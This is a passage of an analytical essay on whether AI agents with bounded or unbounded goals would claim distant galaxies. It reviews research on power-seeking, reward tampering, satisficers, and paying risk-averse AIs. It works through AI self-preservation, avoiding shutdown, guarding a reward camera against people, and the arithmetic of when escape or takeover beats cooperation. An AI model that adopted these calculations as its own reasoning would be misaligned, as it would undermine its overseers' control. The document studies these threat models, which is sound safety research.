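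Some philosophers try to go further by asking where a typical observer should expect to be. The self-indication assumption holds that a hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers like us it predicts. Kipping assumed that such observers appear at a rate proportional to λ, the rate at which waves start, and survive only in unfilled space. Their number is then proportional to λ exp(−kλ), which is greatest when 63% of the universe is full. He offered this as a rough guide. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues instead that if even a few civilizations fill their galaxies, almost all observers should belong to one of them. We don't, so either an extremely small proportion of civilizations grow that large or something is wrong with this way of reasoning. The two arguments differ partly because Kipping leaves out anyone living in the filled regions,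 while the other argument puts nearly all observers there.

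## Which goals gain from more resources?

Agents with unbounded goals can still value an extra galaxy very differently. An agent that wants the greatest total running time gains in proportion to its resources, but one that wants the longest single run does so only while fuel is the sole limit on that run. If protons last 10^35 years on average, doubling the Local Group's hydrogen would extend a one-megawatt process's run of 18 proton lifetimes by only 0.7 lifetimes, because most of the hydrogen would decay before it could be used.

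This affects how much risk an agent should take. Suppose a venture would either multiply the agent's fuel or, with probability r, destroy everything it has. If V is the value of its present fuel and V′ the value of the larger supply, the venture is worthwhile when r < 1 − V/V′. An agent that runs a megawatt process and starts with the Local Group's hydrogen should accept risks up to the following.

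| Goal | To double the fuel | To get 5,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total running time | 50% | 99.98% |
| Longest single run, if protons decay | 3.7% | 32% |
| Longest single run, with each year worth a millionth less than the last | Practically none | Practically none |

### How discounting limits expansion

If an agent discounts the future at a rate δ per year, a benefit t years away counts for e^(−δt) of its full value. At a rate of one in a million per year, a benefit 10 million years away counts for about 0.005% of its full value, and one a billion years away counts for about 10^−434 of it.

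An agent that wants one long run, but discounts the future at a rate of one millionth per year, has no reason to gather fuel from other galaxies. At that rate, an endless run is worth only as much as a million undiscounted years, and the first 20 million years provide all but two billionths of that value. A megawatt process needs about 1,000 tonnes of hydrogen to run that long. The agent may still want spare copies of the process in case one fails during those 20 million years, but it can keep them at nearby stars.

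Discounting has a weaker effect on an agent that adds up the running time of all its copies, because a whole galaxy of copies can start as soon as its craft arrive. If claiming a galaxy costs C now and the galaxy will be worth B on arrival, the trip is worthwhile when

t < ln(B/C)/δ.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion plan, claiming a galaxy takes about as much energy as the Sun emits in 30 microseconds. Suppose the galaxy then supplies as much power as 10^11 Suns, and the agent values the energy it spends and gains by the same measure.

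| Discount per year | Value now of a benefit in 10 million years | Value now of a benefit in a billion years | Longest trip worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically nothing | Practically nothing | 5,800 years |
| One in a million | 0.005% | Practically nothing | 67 million years |
| One in 100 million | 90% | 0.005% | 7 billion years |
| One in a billion | 99% | 37% | 74 billion years |

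These limits are not very sensitive to the energy needed to claim a galaxy. If claiming one took a million times as much, the 67 million years would shrink to 53 million.

At 80% of light speed, a trip of 67 million years covers 54 million light years, roughly the distance to the Virgo cluster. A sphere of that radius contains about one part in 30 million of the affectable universe. Nearly all the galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan are therefore too far away for an agent with a discount rate of one in a million to have any reason to launch directly at them, or to worry that cosmic expansion is carrying them away.

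Discounting at this rate removes the reason to use resources now on very distant galaxies, but the agent might still reach some of them in stages. Discounting shrinks the value of the resources a later launch would use along with its benefit, so copies that had settled Virgo would judge the next cluster just as the agent at home had judged theirs, and would go if it was close enough. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the spread would stop at the edge of the Milky Way, because a trip to Andromeda would be worthwhile only if it took no more than 5,800 years, and no trip could be that fast.

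An agent that values every year equally may still behave as if it discounted later years. If a disaster that no copy can survive has a constant chance h of striking each year, the process has a probability e^(−ht) of still running after t years, so distant years count for less in expectation, exactly as they would with a discount rate of h. But the agent can spend resources to make the disaster less likely, whereas spending them would not change a discount rate that is part of its goal.

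### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

An agent might claim places that matter to it only as sources of supplies, as well as the places where it wants its process to run. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this in words, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled it mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

The model divides the universe into regions, each with a state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its present state. The agent also allocates a pool of resources among the regions. Some actions require particular resources, and an action can use resources up, leave them intact or yield new ones. Resources include techniques as well as matter and energy. To represent space travel, the model gives the agent no effective actions in a region until it has used the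 resources needed to get there.

Each region has a score based on its state when the agent stops, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region whose possible states all have the same score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in a region that preserves the resources it needs and also yields new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than went into them. Suppose the agent's best strategy leaves alone a region it doesn't care about, but the agent has enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there. Adding the cheap lunch doesn't lower the agent's score, so a strategy that takes the region's resources is equally good. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every best strategy takes something from the region. This is true even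 if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

One example is a universe made of rows of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If it values a region containing 0000 and is indifferent to one containing 1011, it will burn all four bits of the second region to turn the first into 1111. If the valued region were already 1111, the agent would have no use for the energy and could leave both regions alone.

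The model implies that an agent will leave a region alone if exploiting it would yield no net resources, if the agent has no use for those resources elsewhere, or if it values the region's present state enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares were partly answering the suggestion that powerful AI systems would ignore humanity because space has so many resources. They replied that abundant resources elsewhere aren't enough to make an agent leave humanity's alone, because it can take both. By the same reasoning, an agent with plenty of hydrogen at home might still want more from other galaxies if it had a use for the extra.

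Distance undermines that comparison. In the model, resources taken from one region are available in every other region at the next step, without loss or delay. In reality, an agent can never bring home energy from more than about 8 billion light years away. If it cares only about a process at home, galaxies beyond that distance can't fuel that process, so the model gives it no reason to exploit them. An agent that values copies of the process wherever they run may have a good reason to claim those galaxies, but it isn't indifferent to them.

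The model also leaves out time and chance. Because only the final state is scored, waiting ten billion years for a resource does not lower the score. A process that ran for ten billion years could score the same as one that ran for a day, unless some region kept a record of how long they lasted. The agent also knows exactly what each action will do, so its craft never get lost and its copies never rebel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that such an agent would take useful resources if they took few resources to acquire. They do not show whether distant galaxies meet that condition.

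### What most goals have in common

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still ask what most goals would lead it to do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies this for agents that move among a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. If each step lasts a year, an agent that discounts rewards by one part in a million per year has γ = 0.999999.

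They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V is the greatest discounted reward the agent can earn starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. With k such states to choose from, its power is k/(k + 1). On this measure the millionth option adds only about one part in a trillion.

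Turner and colleagues work out what "most" goals favour by taking a set of rewards and shuffling which state gets which. Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of two. If one of the three final states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, there are three ways to assign the rewards, and going right is better in two of them. Whatever rewards they start with, at least as many shuffles favour right as favour left.

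Turner and colleagues proved this in general under two sets of conditions. At any discount rate, an action tends to be optimal if the futures it makes possible include a step-for-step copy of every future available through the alternative, though few environments are that regular. If the agent doesn't discount and cares only about its average reward over an endless future, only the places where it could end up need to match, because what happens on the way doesn't affect the average. This implies that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, which would leave the agent in a single state for ever. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's own scoring.

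Only the version without discounting could support claiming distant galaxies, because it allows a journey of any length in return for more options at the end. An agent that discounts values those options less the longer the journey takes. Turner and colleagues show that an action that strictly increases power without discounting also does so if the discount is small enough, but they leave open whether the action also tends to be optimal. How small the discount must be depends on how long the detours are, and at one part in a million a year, a trip of a billion years is far too long. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results on power to agents whose policies fall slightly short of optimal, so those results don't depend on perfect rationality.

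Gaining power can be a detour even when it doesn't require a long journey. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a state with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3. For two thirds of goals, the less powerful state is the better choice because going through the other would be a detour. Likewise, an agent that can already achieve its goal in the Local Group may gain nothing from the extra options in other galaxies.

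These theorems concern a whole collection of goals, so they don't show what a particular agent will do. If an agent is rewarded for keeping a society running on one planet, reassigning its rewards to different outcomes could produce an agent that wants a particular arrangement of dust in Andromeda. Even if most of the goals produced this way favour keeping options open, the original goal may be an exception. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose goals at random, but think it may be hard to specify a goal that avoids harmful power-seeking.

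The result may also depend on how one counts goals. *Instrumental convergence* is about what would serve "most compactly describable goals". A shuffle can easily produce goals that nobody could state briefly, and this way of counting gives them less weight. Keeping a process running is simple to describe, so it would count for more.

### When one position isn't simply more powerful

The theorems so far assume particular kinds of environments and rewards. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used a more general framework. He defined an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent that can only toss a fair coin has one lottery available. If it can also choose heads or tails outright, it has more power, because it can bring about that lottery and others too.

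Tarsney then asked what an agent with random goals would choose. He assumed that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent wants, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and more, the agent is more likely to choose the position with more. If the extra lotteries let the agent improve on the others in every direction, it is almost certain to choose that position. Energy and money might give an agent this kind of improvement, but Tarsney warns that treating them this way involves "quite a bit of idealization".

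He also considered agents that gain control over some outcomes while losing control over others. Their positions may still be comparable if swapping the names of the outcomes would make one set of lotteries contain the other. The tendency to choose the larger set is then weaker and sometimes disappears.

Many positions can't be ranked without knowing the agent's goal. For example, Tarsney constructs a case with ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

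| Agent | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses A for protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please chooses B for a better chance of the one good outcome. Since Tarsney's assumptions allow both kinds of goal, no complete ranking by power can predict what an agent will choose if its goals are unknown.

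Whether an agent should claim galaxies or strengthen its defences at home depends on its goal, and neither plan simply gives it more power. An agent that would be satisfied with any future in which its process survives should mainly want to rule out disasters, and may prefer better defences at home. An agent that would be satisfied only by an enormous total running time needs the galaxies, even if some of its copies might rebel.

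The comparison is easier if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected value could do better from any other position. Almost-absolute power is almost as attractive, so the thesis predicts more about agents that could get it. It may predict very little about agents in a world of many powers, where seeking more power is risky and rules out other things they want.

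An agent that owned every reachable galaxy still couldn't keep a process running forever or bring energy home from beyond the half-range. Some goals might not require that many galaxies. An agent that controlled the Milky Way and faced no rivals might already be able to keep a process running for a billion years with near certainty.

Tarsney assumes a finite number of outcomes, so even the best outcome has a finite value. His results therefore apply to an agent that values running time without limit only if the running time it could achieve is limited, for example by a finite stock of energy. He leaves to future research the case closest to intergalactic expansion, in which success is unlikely and failure would leave the agent much worse off.

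### Worth having and worth pursuing

The usual argument for gathering resources shows that they would be valuable to have. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that this doesn't mean an agent should pursue them. Becoming a billionaire, for example, would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try because he cares more about the time it would take.

One reply is that a superintelligent agent would find resources so easy to obtain that the drawbacks of gathering them wouldn't matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about what the agent wants. His answer is more convincing for some drawbacks than for others. Using up thirty microseconds of sunlight to gain a galaxy is a minor drawback under almost any goal that can use a galaxy. But agents may differ greatly in how much they mind a billion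 years' delay or a small risk of creating a rival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources it doesn't need would only delay the delivery.

Gallow also tested the thesis on agents with random desires. He assumed that the value an agent places on each possible world is drawn independently at random and is equally likely to fall above or below the average. Any two acts with different expected consequences are then equally likely to be the better choice. Knowing only that one of them acquires resources therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to choose it.

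With more than two acts, he found a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, while acts B and C each lead to one of four worlds with equal probability, and no two acts share a world. If the random values follow a bell curve, A is the best choice about 40% of the time, and B and C about 30% each. Averaging over four worlds tends to cancel out very good and very bad results, so A is more likely than B or C to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst.

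A bias against leaving things to chance could count against claiming distant galaxies, because the expedition would take billions of years and may lose its craft or produce rivals. It would not count against the expedition if staying at home left even more to chance. Gallow also found biases towards preserving one's desires and towards having more choices later. He distinguishes having more choices from having more resources or power, although the same act might provide all of them.

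Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that an agent with random goals would tend to favour having more choices later, but neither shows that those choices are worth whatever the agent must give up to get them. Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources would provide more choices if the agent gave up nothing to acquire them. This is plausible, but an agent would have to use some of its existing resources to claim another galaxy.

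### How strong is the reason?

Other philosophers doubt that convergence arguments can support strong predictions. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines several power-seeking theorems, including those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues. According to Tarsney, Thorstad concludes that the theorems neither prove what they are supposed to nor give much support to fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that they depend on fairly specific assumptions, but thinks the underlying idea is partly right.

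Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent might want power only to some extent. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care a little about their people. Similarly, an agent might value more galaxies but stop expanding when the next one isn't worth the risk.

It is also unclear what it means for resources to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of this, and considers whether existing accounts can support dangerous forms of convergence. Some accounts define promotion in terms of probability. Suppose a process has a 10% chance of lasting a billion years if it does nothing, 99.9999% if it places copies at nearby stars, and 99.99995% if it claims other galaxies. Claiming the galaxies makes success about ten times as likely as doing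 nothing would, but adds only one chance in two million over the nearby copies. An agent choosing among these plans should use the second comparison.

Expansion also depends on the agent keeping its goal until the resources arrive. *Instrumental Divergence* supports the usual view that agents tend to preserve their desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. If that is right, an agent could be rational about means and still stop wanting its process to run before its craft reach their destinations. It would need a separate reason to keep its goal, or a design that prevented the goal from changing.

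### Applying the results to a distant galaxy

Together, these results support a limited claim. An agent that can still do better at its goal has a reason to take resources it can use, provided that getting them costs less than they are worth. Whether this reason extends to a particular galaxy depends on quantities that the theorems don't supply. Suppose the galaxy would add a value G when the craft arrive after t years, and the craft succeed with probability p. Launching costs C, and creates a chance r of immediately losing everything of value V that the agent already has. If the other quantities stay small, claiming the galaxy is worthwhile roughly when

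p × G × e^(−δt) > C + r × V.

Suppose an agent already holds one galaxy and is considering another of the same size. If it wants the greatest total running time and doesn't discount, G equals V. If launching also uses negligible resources, it should go whenever success is more likely than disaster, so a 50% chance of success would justify nearly a 50% risk of disaster. If it instead wants a megawatt process to last as long as possible, and protons decay, the second galaxy's hydrogen adds only about 4% to the running time, even if all of it is brought home. The same chance of success then justifies a risk of only about 2%. If the second galaxy is too far away to send anything back, and a copy of the process there would run out of fuel at the same time as the one at home, G is zero apart from the copy's value as a backup. Even a tiny risk to the process at home could then outweigh the benefit.

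## Does a bounded goal remove the reason to expand?

Suppose an agent wants only to keep a one-megawatt process running for a billion years. It assigns a value of 1 to success and 0 to failure. With upkeep, the process needs about 200,000 tonnes of hydrogen, which a small icy moon could supply, and copies at seventy of the Milky Way's stars would protect it well against accidents. The agent doesn't value later years, or additional copies for their own sake, so it seems to have no use for another galaxy.

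The objection also holds for much longer spans. At the same power, running the process for a trillion years would take 200 million tonnes of hydrogen, still a tiny part of what one planetary system holds. If agents with such goals have no reason to expand, premise 5 of the argument for expansion fails for them, no matter how many galaxies their craft could reach.

### Why success is never certain

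Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an artificial intelligence told to make exactly one million paperclips could still have a reason to expand after making them. It might always see some chance that it had hallucinated making the paperclips, or that its memories were false. It would then expect to gain more by continuing to check, and by building more equipment for checking, than by halting. He called this outcome "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the same argument for an agent that wants only ten paperclips.

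The billion-year goal has the same weakness. An agent that maximizes expected utility weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, expected utility equals the probability of success. That probability can keep rising, for example from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, without ever reaching 100%, so the agent can always find a use for more resources.

Doubts about the past are the easier kind to deal with. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a copy of the process isn't running properly, and that a test wrongly passes a faulty copy 1% of the time. One pass cuts the chance of a fault to about one in 100,000. Five independent passes cut it to about one in 10^13 and require only five instruments. All the tests could still share an error, but repeating them wouldn't reveal it. For example, an agent that was hallucinating its results would see the thousandth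 test passed as well, so building the equipment for that test would be a waste. Only a new kind of test could help, and there is no obvious reason why it would need much matter.

A paperclip maker that finds a shortage can make another paperclip, but an agent meant to keep a process running for billions of years could not undo the failure if the process stopped for good after 400 million years. This agent's remaining doubts are therefore mainly about the future, when more resources might provide guards, spares and warnings.

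*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a conclusion like Bostrom's. It considers an agent that learns to seek a reward, such as a number between 0 and 1 that a camera reads from a screen. The agent's training doesn't settle whether it should care about what the number reports or about the number that reaches the camera. If the agent loses little by experimenting, it could test this by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If that worked, it would want to keep the card there. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would then use all available energy to protect the camera and its own computer from interference, including by people. No reading can exceed 1, so the agent would use the extra energy to make it more likely that the camera keeps reading 1.

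### Weighing the risk removed against the risk added

Both arguments show that more protection would be worth having if it had no drawbacks. To find out whether an agent should go and get it, let Δ be the amount by which expansion lowers the probability of failure and ρ the amount by which it raises it. Let κ be the reduction in risk that the agent could have achieved by using the same resources at home. For an agent that cares only about the probability of success, expansion pays when

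Δ > ρ + κ.

Suppose the copies at home leave a 10^-12 chance that accidents end the process within a billion years. Another copy in a distant galaxy would remove all of that risk, but sending it adds a 10^-9 chance of disaster, perhaps because the launch machinery destroys something at home or because the distant copy turns hostile. Launching then raises the probability of failure a thousandfold, to 10^-9, so an agent obsessed with certainty should refuse to launch.

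This still overstates the distant copy's benefit. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing per century, one more copy at a nearby star would remove 99% of the 10^-12 risk. A distant copy would reduce the risk by at most 10^-14 more than the nearby one, so sending it is worthwhile only if doing so adds less risk than that.

Such safety would be very hard to achieve, let alone confirm. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest plan involves 4.13 billion copies. If a single hostile copy could end the process, each copy's chance of turning hostile would have to be less than about 2 × 10^-22 to keep the total risk below 10^-12. Confirming this by testing alone would take more than 10^21 trials. An agent might prove some properties of the design mathematically, but it would have to be just as confident in the proof's assumptions.

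An exchange about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model shows that greater intelligence doesn't fix the argument. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objected that the model leaves out the chance that the agent breaks down. A real system depends on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, and it might destroy something it needs by mistake. Copying itself is also risky, because two copies with different experiences may disagree, and each may conclude that the other is damaged. Neyer thought that an agent in this position might find it safest to look after the other agents around it.

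Donald Hobson replied in the comments that an advanced AI would soon replace these fragile supports with its own machinery, and suggested it might estimate its chance of breaking down at around 10^-40. He also thought it absurd for an agent to trust humans, whose goals differ from its own, more than an exact copy of itself. These are reasonable points against Neyer's conclusion about humans. But if the chance of breakdown at home is 10^-40, expanding can lower that chance by at most 10^-40, and almost any risk in launching craft at other galaxies would outweigh the benefit.

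The case for expansion is stronger if distant copies would survive a danger that local copies would not. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a disaster will destroy every copy in the Local Group within a billion years, and half of these disasters would spare copies elsewhere. Distant copies then remove a risk of 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times the 10^-9 risk of sending them. Hostile neighbours could make the benefit even larger. If an agent saw a 1% chance that another expanding civilization would end its process, and holding the surrounding galaxies would halve that chance, expansion would raise its chance of success by half a percentage point.

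An agent that fears neighbours still has to include κ in its calculation, because it might get most of the same protection by fortifying its home system. It also has time to spend a million years making the launch safer or looking for signs of anyone coming. So uncertainty can justify expansion as protection against a large shared danger, but it justifies expansion against ordinary accidents only if expanding takes almost no resources and is almost perfectly safe.

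### How quickly a goal approaches its limit

A bounded goal that only approaches its limit leaves room for more even if nothing is uncertain. Suppose an agent with resources R values them at

U = 1 − exp(−R/R₀),

where R₀ sets the scale. With resources R₀ the agent has 63% of the maximum, and with ten times as much it has 99.995%. It would still take another galaxy if the galaxy were free and safe.

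We can compare such goals by how much risk they justify. Suppose an agent with resources R could gain unlimited resources, but with probability r it would lose everything. With the exponential goal, it should accept if r is less than exp(−R/R₀). With the slower-growing goal R/(R + R₀), which also has a limit of 1, it should accept if r is less than R₀/(R + R₀). A satiable goal, whose value is the smaller of R/R₀ and 1, justifies no risk once R reaches R₀.

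| Resources the agent already has | Satiable goal | Exponential goal | Slower-growing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₀ | None | 37% | 50% |
| 10 R₀ | None | 0.0045% | 9% |
| 30 R₀ | None | One in 10 trillion | 3% |
| 1,000 R₀ | None | 10^-434 | 0.1% |

The two goals that only approach their limit share the same limit but lead to very different behaviour. An agent with the slower-growing goal that already had a thousand times R₀ would still accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin to get more. An agent with the exponential goal would in practice have stopped expanding long before then.

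The scale matters as much as the shape. If R₀ is what one planetary system holds, an agent with a galaxy would have about 10^11 times R₀, and neither goal would justify a risk of even one in a billion. If R₀ is a million galaxies, an agent with one galaxy has only a millionth of R₀, and it would gamble almost as recklessly as an agent with an unbounded goal. Knowing that a goal is bounded is therefore little help in predicting how much of the universe an agent would claim.

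If accidents strike copies independently, the chance that at least one of n copies survives a century is 1 − m^n, where m is each copy's risk of being destroyed in that time. This is the exponential formula with R = n and R₀ = 1/ln(1/m). When m is 1%, R₀ is about a fifth of a copy, so a handful of copies brings the chance of survival very close to its limit.

### Agents designed to stop at "good enough"

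These calculations concern agents that maximize expected utility. A designer could instead build a satisficer, an agent that looks for a good enough plan and then stops. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 90% of ten is nine. It doesn't go on to fill the universe with paperclips or keep recounting the ten.

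A target for *expected* utility can have odd results, though. A one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips also has an expected value of nine. Likewise, an agent content with an expected duration of a billion years could settle for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion years, with the process ending immediately otherwise.

A threshold on probability avoids this. The designer might tell the agent to find a plan that gives the process at least a 99.9999% chance of lasting a billion years. A few copies at nearby stars could be enough, and the agent would have no reason to improve on them. But the threshold may be out of reach. If a shared danger has a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying every copy in the home galaxy, no plan confined to that galaxy will qualify, and an agent that keeps searching may end up considering other galaxies. A plan that meets the threshold may also stop meeting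 it, for example if the agent discovers a new kind of stellar explosion. The designer would have to specify what the agent does when no plan qualifies.

A threshold also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose, and Armstrong's main argument relies on this. For any utility function, an agent that maximizes it will do at least as well on average as one that satisfices, unless others penalize maximizers or becoming a maximizer itself reduces utility. So if a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach its target. Armstrong's title goes further than his argument, because a satisficer would find this plan acceptable but has no reason to prefer it to any other plan that meets the target. A satisficer that has already placed enough copies at nearby stars needs no new plan. *Satisficer*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists several later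 attempts by Armstrong, from 2015, to define a satisficer that would stay limited.

A satisficer could also leave itself unchanged and build something more ambitious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a very lazy person who could create a hard-working servant would have every reason to do so. Someone who merely stops when a job is done might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. Similarly, an agent might meet its threshold by building a machine that protects the process at any cost, and then do nothing more while the machine claims galaxies.

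A quantilizer limits this danger by making extreme plans rare. The computer scientist Jessica Taylor described the design in *Quantilizers* (2016). The agent starts with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those human engineers might propose, each with a probability. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection.

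Suppose one ordinary plan in 10^12 involves claiming other galaxies, and the agent picks at random from the top thousandth of plans. Even if every expansion plan falls in that top thousandth, the agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing one. That is a strong guarantee for a single decision, but the risk accumulates in a process that must run for a billion years. If the agent makes one such decision per century, the chance that it ever picks an expansion plan could reach 1%. If it makes one a day, the guarantee no longer limits the risk. The agent could instead choose once among complete billion-year plans, but no human has ever carried one out, so a designer would have little to base the collection of ordinary plans on.

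Designers might also penalize side effects. The agent would maximize U − λD, where D measures how much the world differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and λ is the penalty's weight. For an agent whose goal is nearly complete, λ could be tiny. If claiming another galaxy would add only 10^-12 to the chance of success, a penalty of 10^-11 for claiming it would outweigh that gain.

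D is hard to measure over such a long time. Running a process for a billion years is itself a large effect, so the penalty must exempt the process without exempting everything the agent does to protect it. Nobody could say in detail what the galaxy would have looked like after a billion years without the agent. D would be enormous whatever the agent did if it counted every difference, but if it counted only a few broad features, the agent could cause harm outside those features without penalty. A badly chosen measure might even give the agent a reason to gather power so that it could keep the world close to the state from which D is measured.

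### Would artificial agents be content with little?

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems probably can't be. A person's desire for oxygen can be satisfied, so a diver with enough air doesn't stockpile more. But the same person may also want to improve the world, and because that desire has no obvious end, the person is hard to satisfy overall. Similarly, an AI might be able to satisfy most of its many preferences with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the sake of one preference that needs more.

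They give two other ways a modest goal could become demanding. An AI might never be certain it had succeeded, as Bostrom argues. Or it might want to guard something until the end of time, and so gather matter to build defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years later. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use extra energy to make sure the car was red and to stop anyone from painting it blue.

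A single open-ended preference can give an agent with a bounded goal a reason to expand, even if that preference has little weight. Suppose an agent values a billion-year run at 1 and each additional galaxy at one part in 10^12. Claiming 4.13 billion galaxies would then add 0.4% to its total value, so the agent should accept up to about a 0.4% risk of losing everything to get them. The billion-year goal alone would never justify that risk. But if each galaxy were worth only one part in 10^20, all of them together would add 4 × 10^-11, and a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything would be enough to outweigh the gain.

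A weak preference might also be enough to keep an agent at home, if it cared even slightly about leaving other galaxies undisturbed. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that nobody knows how to give an AI such a preference reliably. They also argue that an AI with more complicated goals is more likely to have at least one that is difficult or impossible to satisfy. This seems right, but such an AI is also more likely to have goals that expansion would harm.

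An AI satisfied with few resources could still endanger the people around it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with a single solar system might want ours. It might treat people as a threat because they could build a rival, or it might make the Earth uninhabitable while extracting materials. A bounded goal gives an agent a reason to leave distant galaxies alone, but much less reason to spare nearby resources, which take less time and risk to acquire.

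Another of their arguments is about which AI systems people will build. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that companies compete to sell systems that work hard for their users. Such competition may well favour ambitious AI systems over contented ones. That would make bounded goals less common, but it would not give an agent that already has one a new reason to expand.

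#### Paying risk-averse systems

Other researchers see bounded goals as a possible safety measure. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AI systems to value money and other resources according to

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. This is the exponential goal again, with R₀ = 1/α. If α is 0.01, R₀ is $100, so even a few hundred dollars brings the system close to its limit.

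Their purpose is to make cooperation more attractive than rebellion. Suppose a system thinks that a rebellion would win it the whole universe with probability s and leave it with nothing otherwise. If it cooperates, it expects its developers to pay it x dollars with probability p, and nothing otherwise. It prefers to cooperate when

x > (1/α) ln(p/(p − s)).

With a 50% chance of winning the universe and a 51% chance of being paid, the payment has to be about $394. If the system discounts the future at 10% a year, that comes to about ten cents a day. A system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want a payment of more than half the universe.

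Anna Salamon had discussed the idea, from joint work with Carl Shulman, in a talk called *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. Her first example was a young AI, confined to a box, that estimates an 80% chance of success if it tries to escape. By Thornley and MacAskill's formula, $220 would be enough to keep that AI in the box if it were 90% confident of being paid.

Under the formula, the required payment also grows without bound as s approaches p, and once s is larger than p, no payment is enough. An AI that is almost sure it can take over the universe will therefore try, however quickly its goal approaches the limit. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems and use those systems' work to align the more powerful ones that follow.

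Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. A system with a very high α might steal $10 if it were 99% sure of getting away with it, instead of waiting for a larger payment it was only 51% sure of receiving. A much lower α, one in a million, would still allow a deal, but the payment would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a superintelligent system's work would be worth far more than that.

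Remaining uncertainty could also give such a system a reason to rebel. If it wants paperclips, spending its wages on them might have unpredictable effects on how many exist in the distant future. A takeover would give it more control over those effects, and a risk-averse system dislikes unpredictable results. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this advantage is extremely small and that slightly higher pay would outweigh it.

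Unlike a satisficer, a system with this utility function still maximizes expected utility, so it would gain nothing by turning itself into a maximizer. Thornley and MacAskill also argue that its preferences avoid the usual inconsistencies that might lead an agent to revise them, such as accepting a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. They admit that choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise, but a system with these preferences wouldn't consider it a mistake.

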